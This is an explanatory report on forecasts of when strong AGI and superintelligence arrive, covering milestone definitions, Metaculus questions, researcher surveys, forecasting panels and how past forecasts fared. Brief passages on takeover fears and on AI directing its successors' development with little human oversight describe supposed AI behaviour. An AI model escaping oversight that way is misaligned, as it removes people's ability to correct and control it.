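# Forecasts of when strong AGI arrives and what the world looks like shortly after

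## What strong AGI means and how to read a forecast of it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do almost everything a human mind can do. Definitions vary, so a forecast date for AGI means little until the forecaster explains what would count. In this report, strong AGI means an AI system at least as good as capable humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including software, science, law, accounting, management and most other work that people do in their heads or at a screen. No such system exists as of December 2026.

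Forecasters disagree about when strong AGI will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research during 2027. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives even odds of full automation by 2040. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, interviewed the two together in late November, expecting a debate, and found that they agreed on a good deal. Erdil gave about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, that an intelligence explosion, meaning a runaway improvement of AI by AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. They disagree here too, but less than the thirteen-year gap between their dates for full automation suggests.

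Opinion has also moved fast among people who worry about an AI takeover. They used to fear that rogue superintelligence might arrive in perhaps a decade, and now fear it within the next few years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Even among them, few predict catastrophe within months.

### The milestones

The AI Futures Project has largely dropped the word AGI from its modelling and instead forecasts when several narrower events will happen. Other forecasters now use its terms.

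The Automated Coder (AC) is the easiest of these events to reach. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines a company as having an AC when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This standard is stricter than one based on the share of code that AI writes. A company whose models write nearly all its code may still rely on a few hundred engineers to review it and fix the hard parts. If the company would rather give up the models than those engineers, it does not have an AC.

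A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can also do the rest of the research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put it at roughly the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. A SAR must have research taste, the main thing an AC may lack, which is the ability to set directions, pick the experiments that deserve scarce computing power, and draw the right lesson from the results.

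The AI Futures Project's version of strong AGI is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which equals or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of mental work, not just coding and AI research. The group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) sets a test for it. If the system were placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it would have to be able to fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States. It would not have to do them all at once, because there may not be enough chips, but it would have to be able to do any tenth of them on half of the country's AI computing power.

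Superintelligence (ASI) means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the same model, the gap between an ASI and the best human is twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. If the median professional scored 50 on a skill scale and the best human 80, superintelligence would begin at 140. Most professions have no such scale, so the twofold gap mainly conveys the size of the jump.

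Forecasting machines that do every job, including nursing, roofing and childcare, is different again, because those machines also need bodies, which someone has to build. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for unaided machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median date for the automation of all human occupations was 2116. Some of that 69-year gap must come from the wording of the questions, since a machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job. The next section discusses the gap.

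Two people can therefore give dates decades apart without disagreeing about the technology. Suppose two engineers both expect AI to take over AI research in 2029 and match top experts in 2031, and robots to take over the last manual trades in 2060. Asked when AGI will arrive, one might answer 2029, thinking of AI research, while the other answers 2060, thinking of all human work. An audience would mistake the first for an enthusiast and the second for a sceptic.

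Careful forecasters distinguish between the events. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, forecasts AI as good as the best humans at AI research within a couple of years, and AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines the March 2025 statement by Claude developer Anthropic that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic described this as AI with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, which is close to TED-AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, adds events that are not capabilities, such as the first large effect on the physical world and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

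People most often confuse the milestones when discussing jobs. The TED-AI test concerns what a system could do if deployed, so a system could pass while most of the people it could replace were still working. Narayanan (2026) goes further in *What will be left for us to work on?*, arguing that no milestone a company might reach in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Someone can accept this argument and still expect TED-AI in 2028.

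### Most likely year, median and range

Any careful forecast of a date is based on a probability distribution. The forecaster divides 100% of the probability among the years in which the milestone might arrive and the possibility that it never does. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the date by which the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. A range usually runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, leaving out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability.

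These numbers can lie far apart. Here is an invented forecast from the end of 2026:

| The milestone arrives in | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 14% | 14% |
| 2028 | 12% | 26% |
| 2029 | 10% | 36% |
| 2030 | 8% | 44% |
| 2031 | 6% | 50% |
| 2032–2040 | 22% | 72% |
| 2041–2060 | 18% | 90% |
| after 2060, or never | 10% | 100% |

No single year beats 2027, so 2027 is the most likely year. Yet the forecaster puts 86% on the milestone not arriving in 2027. The median falls at the end of 2031, and the range runs from the autumn of 2027 to 2060. Statisticians call this shape right-skewed. An event that has not happened yet cannot arrive earlier than today, but all sorts of obstacles can delay it, and the probability trails off to the right. (The average is useless here: with any weight at all on "never", it has no finite value.)

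Real forecasts look much the same. At the end of 2025, Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, put the 10th percentile for the Automated Coder at mid-2027, the median at mid-2032 and the 90th percentile at 2085. The median is five years after the 10th percentile but more than fifty years before the 90th.

The median of a skewed forecast also moves later with each year the milestone isn't reached. If 2027 passes without the milestone and the invented forecaster learns nothing else, they have to scale the remaining 86% of the probability up to 100%. This moves the median almost three years later, to late 2034, even though they haven't changed their mind about anything.

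*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario in the field, describes AI passing the human level in mid-2027 and becoming superintelligent by early 2028, as summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Many readers took the title for a confident prediction. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI at publication was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031.

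By January 2026 those medians had moved to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035. Several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Independent, compared the old most likely year with a different kind of number, the date the group's new model gives when every input is set to its median value. The Washington Post also compared the old most likely year with Kokotajlo's new median. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains the error and acknowledges that the group had not given much prominence to its old medians or its new most likely year. Kokotajlo's median had moved by between two and three years, but the shift looks like three or four when measured from 2027, the old most likely year.

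Some of the same articles treated a model's output as the opinion of the people who built it. For *AI 2027*, two versions of the group's model put superhuman coding in 2027 and 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he had added time in case the model was missing something. The AI Futures Project calls such adjusted figures "all-things-considered" forecasts, and they are the right ones for comparing different people's views.

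### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

In their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues expect a SAR in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Their forecast is therefore conditional on companies and governments doing nothing serious to hold AI back. An unconditional forecast of what will actually happen has to include a guess about politics.

A forecast that assumes no slowdown can put the chance of strong AGI by a given date above 50% even when the forecaster's unconditional probability is below 50%. Suppose a forecaster gives strong AGI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development down, and sees a 30% chance of a slowdown severe enough to cut that to 10%. The unconditional probability is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%.

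The condition matters more than usual in this field because some forecasters with the shortest timelines are trying to prevent it from being met. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and thezvi notes that such collective action would lengthen everyone's timelines. If a treaty halts the largest training runs in 2027 and no SAR appears, the conditional forecast will be neither right nor wrong. Conditional forecasts are a fair way to forecast a technology, but they are harder to prove wrong.

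### Recursive self-improvement and takeoff

The idea that AI could speed up its own development dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could therefore design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). This process is now called recursive self-improvement. AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster.

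"Recursive self-improvement" covers a wide range of meanings. In *Iron Makes Iron* (Hyperdimensional, 2026), Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes weak recursion, where a technology is a key input to its own production, from strong recursion. Ball points out that the ordinary use of AI to improve AI is a longstanding practice, but worries about AI that controls the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues at the think tank RAND reported in October 2026, in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

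Takeoff is the period between a milestone such as automated AI research and superintelligence. Its length depends on whether better AI researchers speed up progress more than it slows as the remaining improvements get harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of AI's research speed takes six months. Ten doublings would take about 19 months if each takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, but 13 years if each takes 1.2 times as long.

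Both multipliers come from the AI Futures Project. The typical value in its *AI 2027* model was about 0.7. By December 2025, the typical value in its revised model was 1.2 when better research taste alone drove progress, though doublings still got faster in 38% of the simulations. Growing supplies of chips would shorten the slow case. Even so, the group's typical case had changed from speeding up to slowing down largely because it rethought the model, which is a reason to treat any estimate of takeoff as uncertain. Kokotajlo wrote at the time that he trusted the model less on takeoff than on arrival dates.

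Forecasters disagree most about the software-only version, in which the stock of chips stays fixed, the supply of real-world data stays roughly fixed, and AI researchers keep finding ways to get more out of both. Erdil says this could produce something like ten years of progress in six months, and gives that a 10–20% chance over the next three years. A bottleneck, meaning a step that stays slow however fast the others become, could stop it. The most likely one is computing power for experiments, because even a million AI researchers would have to wait for their test runs to finish. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) argues against the belief in a fast takeoff.

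At the end of 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within one year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three years.

These odds affect what to expect in the near term, which here means roughly the first five years after strong AGI arrives. With a fast takeoff, people would spend most of those years alongside systems far beyond any human expert, and institutions would have had only months to prepare. With a slow takeoff, AI would be about as good as a top professional during that period, and the amount available would depend on how many chips the world could make and power. Offices, hospitals and courts would be deciding what to hand over to it while people still understood most of what it did.

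## The Metaculus forecast of the first general AI system

One of the most quoted dates for AGI comes from Metaculus, a website where anyone can put probabilities on future events. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started it. Its users compete for points, leaderboard places and sometimes cash prizes, but unlike traders on a prediction market, they stake no money.

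On questions about dates, each forecaster spreads probability over the possible years. Metaculus combines these forecasts into a "Community Prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, so a few dozen new forecasts can move it noticeably even on a question with nearly two thousand forecasters. The site publishes the median along with the 25th and 75th percentiles. Its ranges therefore cover only the middle half of the probability and look narrower than the 10th-to-90th ranges in the previous section.

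The method has a good record on short-term questions. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, when the community gives an event a 70% chance, it happens about 70% of the time, and the Community Prediction reached the 97.7th percentile in Astral Codex Ten's 2024 forecasting contest. Nobody has a comparable record on questions that take decades to settle.

### The four tests

Metaculus's main AGI question opened in August 2020. To qualify, a single AI system must pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a model car, score 90% on a broad knowledge test and solve 90% of a set of programming problems. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, gives the full criteria. The system must be "unified", so a set of separate specialist programs would not count. It should be able to explain an answer from the knowledge test, for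 example, or describe its progress on the car.

The knowledge test is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law and medicine, that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020. The best models have scored above 90% on it since 2024. The original criteria required both a 90% average and at least 75% in every subject, but a stored page in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* shows that only the 90% average remained by March 2026.

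The programming problems come from a collection called APPS and are like those employers set in job interviews. The system gets one try at each, and its program must pass every check. Current models can probably meet this criterion, since developers have mostly moved on to harder tests, but developers rarely publish APPS scores, so there is no recent official result.

In the Turing test, judges exchange text, images and audio files with the AI and with people, and try to work out which is which. They are supposed to ask difficult questions that favour the humans. The AI only has to pass once. A model could fail because it knows too much or answers too fast, or because companies generally train their models to admit to being AI. Staging the test would also take a company time and bring it little benefit. Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market on a high-quality test of this kind, was still open in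 May 2026.

The question can resolve through a public demonstration, a confident and credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. It resolves to the day the developers first described the system in public, even if the ruling comes later.

### The weaker question

Seven months earlier, a Metaculus user, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, had posed an easier version. It has no robot. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reprints the criteria, all of which a typical college-educated person could easily meet:

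- passing a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest
- scoring 90% on Winograd puzzles, in which common sense has to settle what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
- beating three quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from pictures of the pages
- exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

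Current models can easily solve the puzzles and the school mathematics. The remaining difficulty probably lies in conditions that suited the AI of 2020. For instance, the system's training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams, and a model trained on much of the web has almost certainly seen more. Few companies have reason to train a special model that meets this condition, or to train their best model to play an Atari game from the 1980s.

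### The model car

The robotics test is the clearest obstacle to resolving the stronger question. The system must assemble a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions and without help.

The best evidence from a real factory is a month old. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest robot-control model on 10 November. *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (Infobae, 2026) describes a pilot in which a humanoid robot used the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each vehicle needed, with 96% success.

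Assembling a model car takes many such steps. Suppose it takes 100, and one failure ruins the car. A robot that gets each step right 96% of the time would finish fewer than two cars in a hundred, and it would need about 99.3% per step to finish half of them. Real robots can recover from some mistakes, and the one at Mercedes-Benz filled gaps in its trays without help. But fitting small parts together is harder than laying brackets in a tray. According to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, DeepMind's previous model succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in.

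The system that builds the car must also pass the other three tests. DeepMind's robot runs on a specialised model supervised by a general language model, and the judges would have to decide whether the pair counts as one system. A general model that controlled the robot directly would avoid that question. In November the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had nine general models write code to control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, according to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. All nine steered the robot around a warehouse perfectly, but they mostly failed at grasping. They got five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 trials and no laundry into the washing machine. They moved boxes by squeezing them between the robot's palms.

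Models do even worse on longer jobs. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports on Robots' Last Exam, a benchmark released on 28 November with 16 complete jobs in simulated cafés, shops and laboratories. None of the nine models finished a job when it had to control a realistic robot body. With free-floating grippers in place of the body, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, still finished only five of the 16, so much of the difficulty, but not all of it, lies in controlling arms and joints.

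The criteria set no time limit and require only one successful build. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can control a robot arm directly but has to stop for seconds at a time to plan its next movement. These pauses rule it out for most factory work, but it could still meet the criteria by building a model car, even if it took several weeks and ruined twenty kits first. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) predicts that overcoming the obstacles to useful humanoid workers will take many years, perhaps decades. Several of these obstacles, such as cost, durability and safety around people, don't matter for the model car, so a robot may well pass this test long before robots replace factory workers.

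### How the median has moved

The first two readings in the table come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The February 2026 reading comes from 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers charity, and the March one comes from Longterm Wiki. The others come from stored copies of Metaculus pages, including *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020).

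| Date of reading | Median for the first general AI system | Middle half of the probability | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | mid-2057 | not given | 35 |
| Spring 2023 | October 2031 | not given | 8½ |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | 5 |
| August 2025 | July 2032 | November 2027 to December 2041 | 7 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | 7½ |
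| February 2026 | 2033 | from 2029 | 7 |
| March 2026 | August 2032 | not given | 6½ |
| June 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029 to June 2041 | 6½ |
| July to October 2026 (latest) | 8 November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | 4 |

In 2020, the median forecast put the first general AI system about 50 years away. The median fell most steeply in the year when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, and The Decoder says advances in language models probably caused the drop.

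The median moved three years later over eight months of 2025. The usual drift of a skewed forecast probably explains only part of that. Most of the move had happened by the August reading. The median then slipped by almost another year by the end of October, after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August to a lukewarm reception. The forecasting company FutureSearch lists Kokotajlo, Lifland and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the forecasters whose dates also moved later between 2025 and 2026.

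Every individual forecaster on FutureSearch's list who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date, while the Metaculus median was six months later in June than in March. The median then moved more than two years earlier within four months. This shift came during a run of AI progress that had surprised most forecasters. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with actual progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters (people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions), AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress.

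These are correlations, and no one has shown that any particular release moved the median. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so a burst of activity by a few dozen users could account for much of a swing. The forecast for the weaker question also moved earlier at about the same time, from June 2028 to September 2027, which makes a fluke on one question less likely, although many of the same people probably forecast both.

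### What the date is good for

80,000 Hours criticises the definition as both too strict and too lax. It is too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind the rest of AI. An AI could do most office work and a good deal of science, but the question would stay open if it couldn't assemble a model car. The definition is too lax because none of the four tests requires long independent projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The AI Futures Project's TED-AI is almost the opposite, since it requires nearly every kind of office work but no robotics.

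On another Metaculus question, the median forecast is 28 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence. Counting from September 2027, superintelligence would arrive in January 2030, ten months before the median date for a system that can, among other things, build the car. This is only a rough check, because it adds medians and different people answered the questions. Still, if many of the same forecasters expect superintelligence by around November 2030, it would be strange to read that date as when AI first matches people at mental work.

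Forecasters also have little incentive to work on this question. Metaculus awards points when a question resolves, and this one is scheduled to close on 24 December 2199. Someone who thinks AGI will come in 2060 would have to wait more than thirty years to be proved right, and could earn points much sooner by forecasting next year's elections. 80,000 Hours points out that the people who forecast AGI anyway tend to be unusually interested in AI, and they may expect AGI sooner than most people do.

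A flawed question can still show which way opinion is moving if it stays the same, and this one nearly has. Metaculus relaxed the knowledge test, and the group of forecasters has grown and changed, but the robot and Turing test requirements remain. Those changes can't explain a fall from 35 years away to 4. The smaller swings of 2025 and 2026 are much less informative, and the exact date deserves little weight. In spring 2023 the community expected weakly general AI in January 2026. That month has passed and that question is still open, though probably as much because of its awkward criteria as because of the state of AI.

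### Five years after AGI

In July 2024 Metaculus opened a series of questions about the world five years after AGI. Metaculus gave these values in the second half of 2026, apart from the one for basic income, which comes from a July copy of Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there be universal basic income?*

| Five years after AGI | Forecast | Middle half | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is universal basic income | 25% chance | | 181 |
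| Humans are extinct | 1% chance | | 168 |
| World population | 8.79 billion | 8.4 to 9.28 billion | 41 |
| US employment-to-population ratio | 39.7% | 17.7% to 55.6% | 28 |
| Annual growth of the world economy | 7.4% | 3.4% to 11.6% | 35 |
| People in extreme poverty | 6.5% | 3.2% to 8.3% | 35 |

The population figure is close to what demographers already expect for the mid-2030s, but the employment figure would be a much bigger change. Just under 60% of American adults have jobs today, so the median implies that about a third of those jobs would disappear while the world economy grows at more than twice its recent rate. Only 28 people made the employment forecast, and their range runs from a modest decline to fewer than one in five adults working. Forecasters don't expect a basic income to make up for the lost jobs. They gave it a 35% chance in March 2026, which fell to 25% as the number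 of forecasters almost doubled.

*‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, which announced the series, advised readers to examine the reasoning behind some long-term forecasts before giving them much weight. Its author, then at Metaculus, personally put the chance of doom at around 60%. The Metaculus community puts the chance of extinction at 1%, down from 2% in October 2025. The scoring system can do little to settle that disagreement, because a forecaster who correctly predicted extinction would not be alive to receive the points.

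## Surveys of AI researchers and expert forecasters

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, so its median may mostly reflect the views of AI enthusiasts. Surveys try to avoid this by choosing whom to ask. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of these surveys. It emails people who have published at leading AI conferences and asks when machines will outperform humans. Researchers answered the fourth and newest round in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026.

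Survey respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The 2016 forecast was 2061, so the expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024. But the 2024 survey gave 2098 as the date by which machines could do every occupation.

The gap has appeared in every round. The earlier dates in the table come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, and the earlier respondent counts come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

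| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

For the newest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and about 10% replied. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey. This may make the forecast date too late. But people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to go into AI research, which would make the date too early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this bias among the weaknesses of expert surveys. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

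The answers are also two years old. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and 22% of them said AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Another 44% expected it within five years, but 52% said AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small and the definition of AGI is looser than AI Impacts', so the poll is only weak evidence that opinion has moved since 2024.

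### Why the same field gives two dates

The 2023 round is the best place to examine the gap, because Grace and colleagues published its exact wording. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labor" arrives when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, respondents were told to ignore roles such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

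Since jobs are made up of tasks, Grace and colleagues call the 69-year gap surprising, and they say they don't know what causes it.

The order of the questions may have contributed. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about such a job will probably give a late date for all occupations. The people asked about tasks did not answer similar questions first. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so some of those asked about occupations may have allowed for wars or bans, though it is hard to see how this could add decades.

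Respondents may also think about jobs differently from tasks. "Surgeon" brings to mind licences, hospitals and patients who want a human to operate, while "every task" may bring to mind a list of tests like the ones AI researchers have watched models pass one after another. The instruction to ignore adoption should have removed this difference, but respondents may not have followed it.

Respondents may instead have skimmed the question and read "every task" as "most tasks I can think of". But carelessness alone would scatter the answers in both directions, and the date for occupations has been at least 56 years later than the date for tasks in all four rounds. Few respondents had reason to notice the inconsistency, since 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and only 774 answered the one about occupations.

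Forecasts can depend on the question's format even when the definition of the milestone stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. They asked the other half how likely the milestone was within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. They then fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. For machines that can do every task, the average reached 50% in 17 years with the first format and 34 years with the second.

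A single year from such a survey could therefore be off by decades because of the wording alone. Changes between rounds that use the same wording are more informative, and both dates moved earlier in each of the last two rounds. Even so, 2042 is within the range from an earlier survey. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) found a median of 2040 to 2050 for high-level machine intelligence. Researchers' dates later drifted to around 2060 and have now returned to that range.

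AI Impacts also asks what happens after high-level machine intelligence arrives. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans in all professions within two years of that point, and a 60% chance within 30 years. Most AI researchers did not expect a fast takeoff. In the 2024 round the median respondent gave a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier.

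### The 2022 tournament

AI researchers know the technology but may be no better than anyone else at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In 2022 it brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months they forecast the answers to many questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, mainly about threats to humanity. They debated in teams, and the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

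The organisers counted AGI as having arrived if the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that it had. Hadshar and the institute reported that the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. The AI experts gave 9%, 46% and 87%, but there were only five of them. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The wording problem also affects superforecasters. The thirty or so who answered the Bostrom question gave a 21% chance of AGI by 2050, but in a follow-up survey, 78 superforecasters gave a median chance of 13% by 2070. The follow-up defined AGI as AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or transform the world just as much. The two results may be compatible, because this is a stricter test than one philosopher's opinion and more people answered the follow-up. Quoting either as "the superforecasters' forecast of AGI"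 would be misleading.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In mid-2025 the institute began a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. The institute repeats some questions to see whether panelists have changed their minds.

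The survey asked for AGI dates in its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Apart from the cost limit, this is an easier test than TED-AI, which has to match top experts.

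The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median date was 2050, and the middle half of the probability ran from 2039 to 2065.

Because of the "if so", AGI becomes as likely as not only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (80% of 62.5% is 50%). Going by the experts' quartiles, that happens in roughly 2057, though this estimate combines medians that may come from different people. The date also depends on a majority of the panel agreeing, which could happen some time after the system appears.

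The table compares the three groups. The software forecasts concern the longest tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. The last row uses Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, on which 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

| Wave 8 forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
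|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | not given |
| AI completes 8-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest software task by end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Average impact of AI by 2040 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |

Superforecasters now expect AGI three years sooner than the experts do. In the 2022 tournament, on a version of the Metaculus question without the model car, their median was 2060, 14 years later than the experts' median of 2046. The questions and the panels differ, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large change. The public's average rating of AI's impact rose by only 0.07 in nine months, compared with 0.20 for the experts and 0.39 for the superforecasters.

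*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a mistake in how the institute reported a question about whether AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. The institute had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030, but its report described the answers as the probability of rapid progress. Someone who was certain that progress would be slow but expected a fifth of the panel to choose "rapid" would answer 20%.

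The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the tenth wave, from June and July 2026, in which the panel forecast what the world would look like after slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. With rapid progress, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050, compared with 1.65 million if progress is slow. American life expectancy in 2100 would be 95 instead of 85. Many panellists doubted that new drugs would help much soon, because poverty and weak health systems keep deaths high. The panel also expected people to be hardly any happier. Average life satisfaction worldwide is 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, and no group's median forecast exceeded 6.1 in any scenario.

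### How the forecasts have turned out

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to resolve from the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, though the superforecasters did so by more. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025. Across that result and three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the superforecasters had assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

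The newer LEAP forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two passed $100 billion by July, according to Todd. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. He forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026, but the best score reached 94% in September. The panel's median forecasts for the longest software task AI could complete became outdated even sooner. The record was an hour and a half when the survey's eighth wave opened. On 8 May, three days before the wave closed, the research group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model, already above the public's forecast for December and close to the experts'.

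The forecasts were furthest off on unsolved mathematics. In AI Impacts' 2024 round, the median date for AI solving a problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that LEAP's experts gave a median 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help solve one, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. Todd notes that OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

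Some forecasters have expected faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace their scenario described, judged by the scenario's own measures. They later raised that figure to about 75%. Todd finds that company leaders were a little too optimistic, and that developments they expected in six months generally took six to 18. Bolder predictions have been less accurate. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists four misses among five settled predictions, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site selects the most attention-grabbing claims, so its record is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

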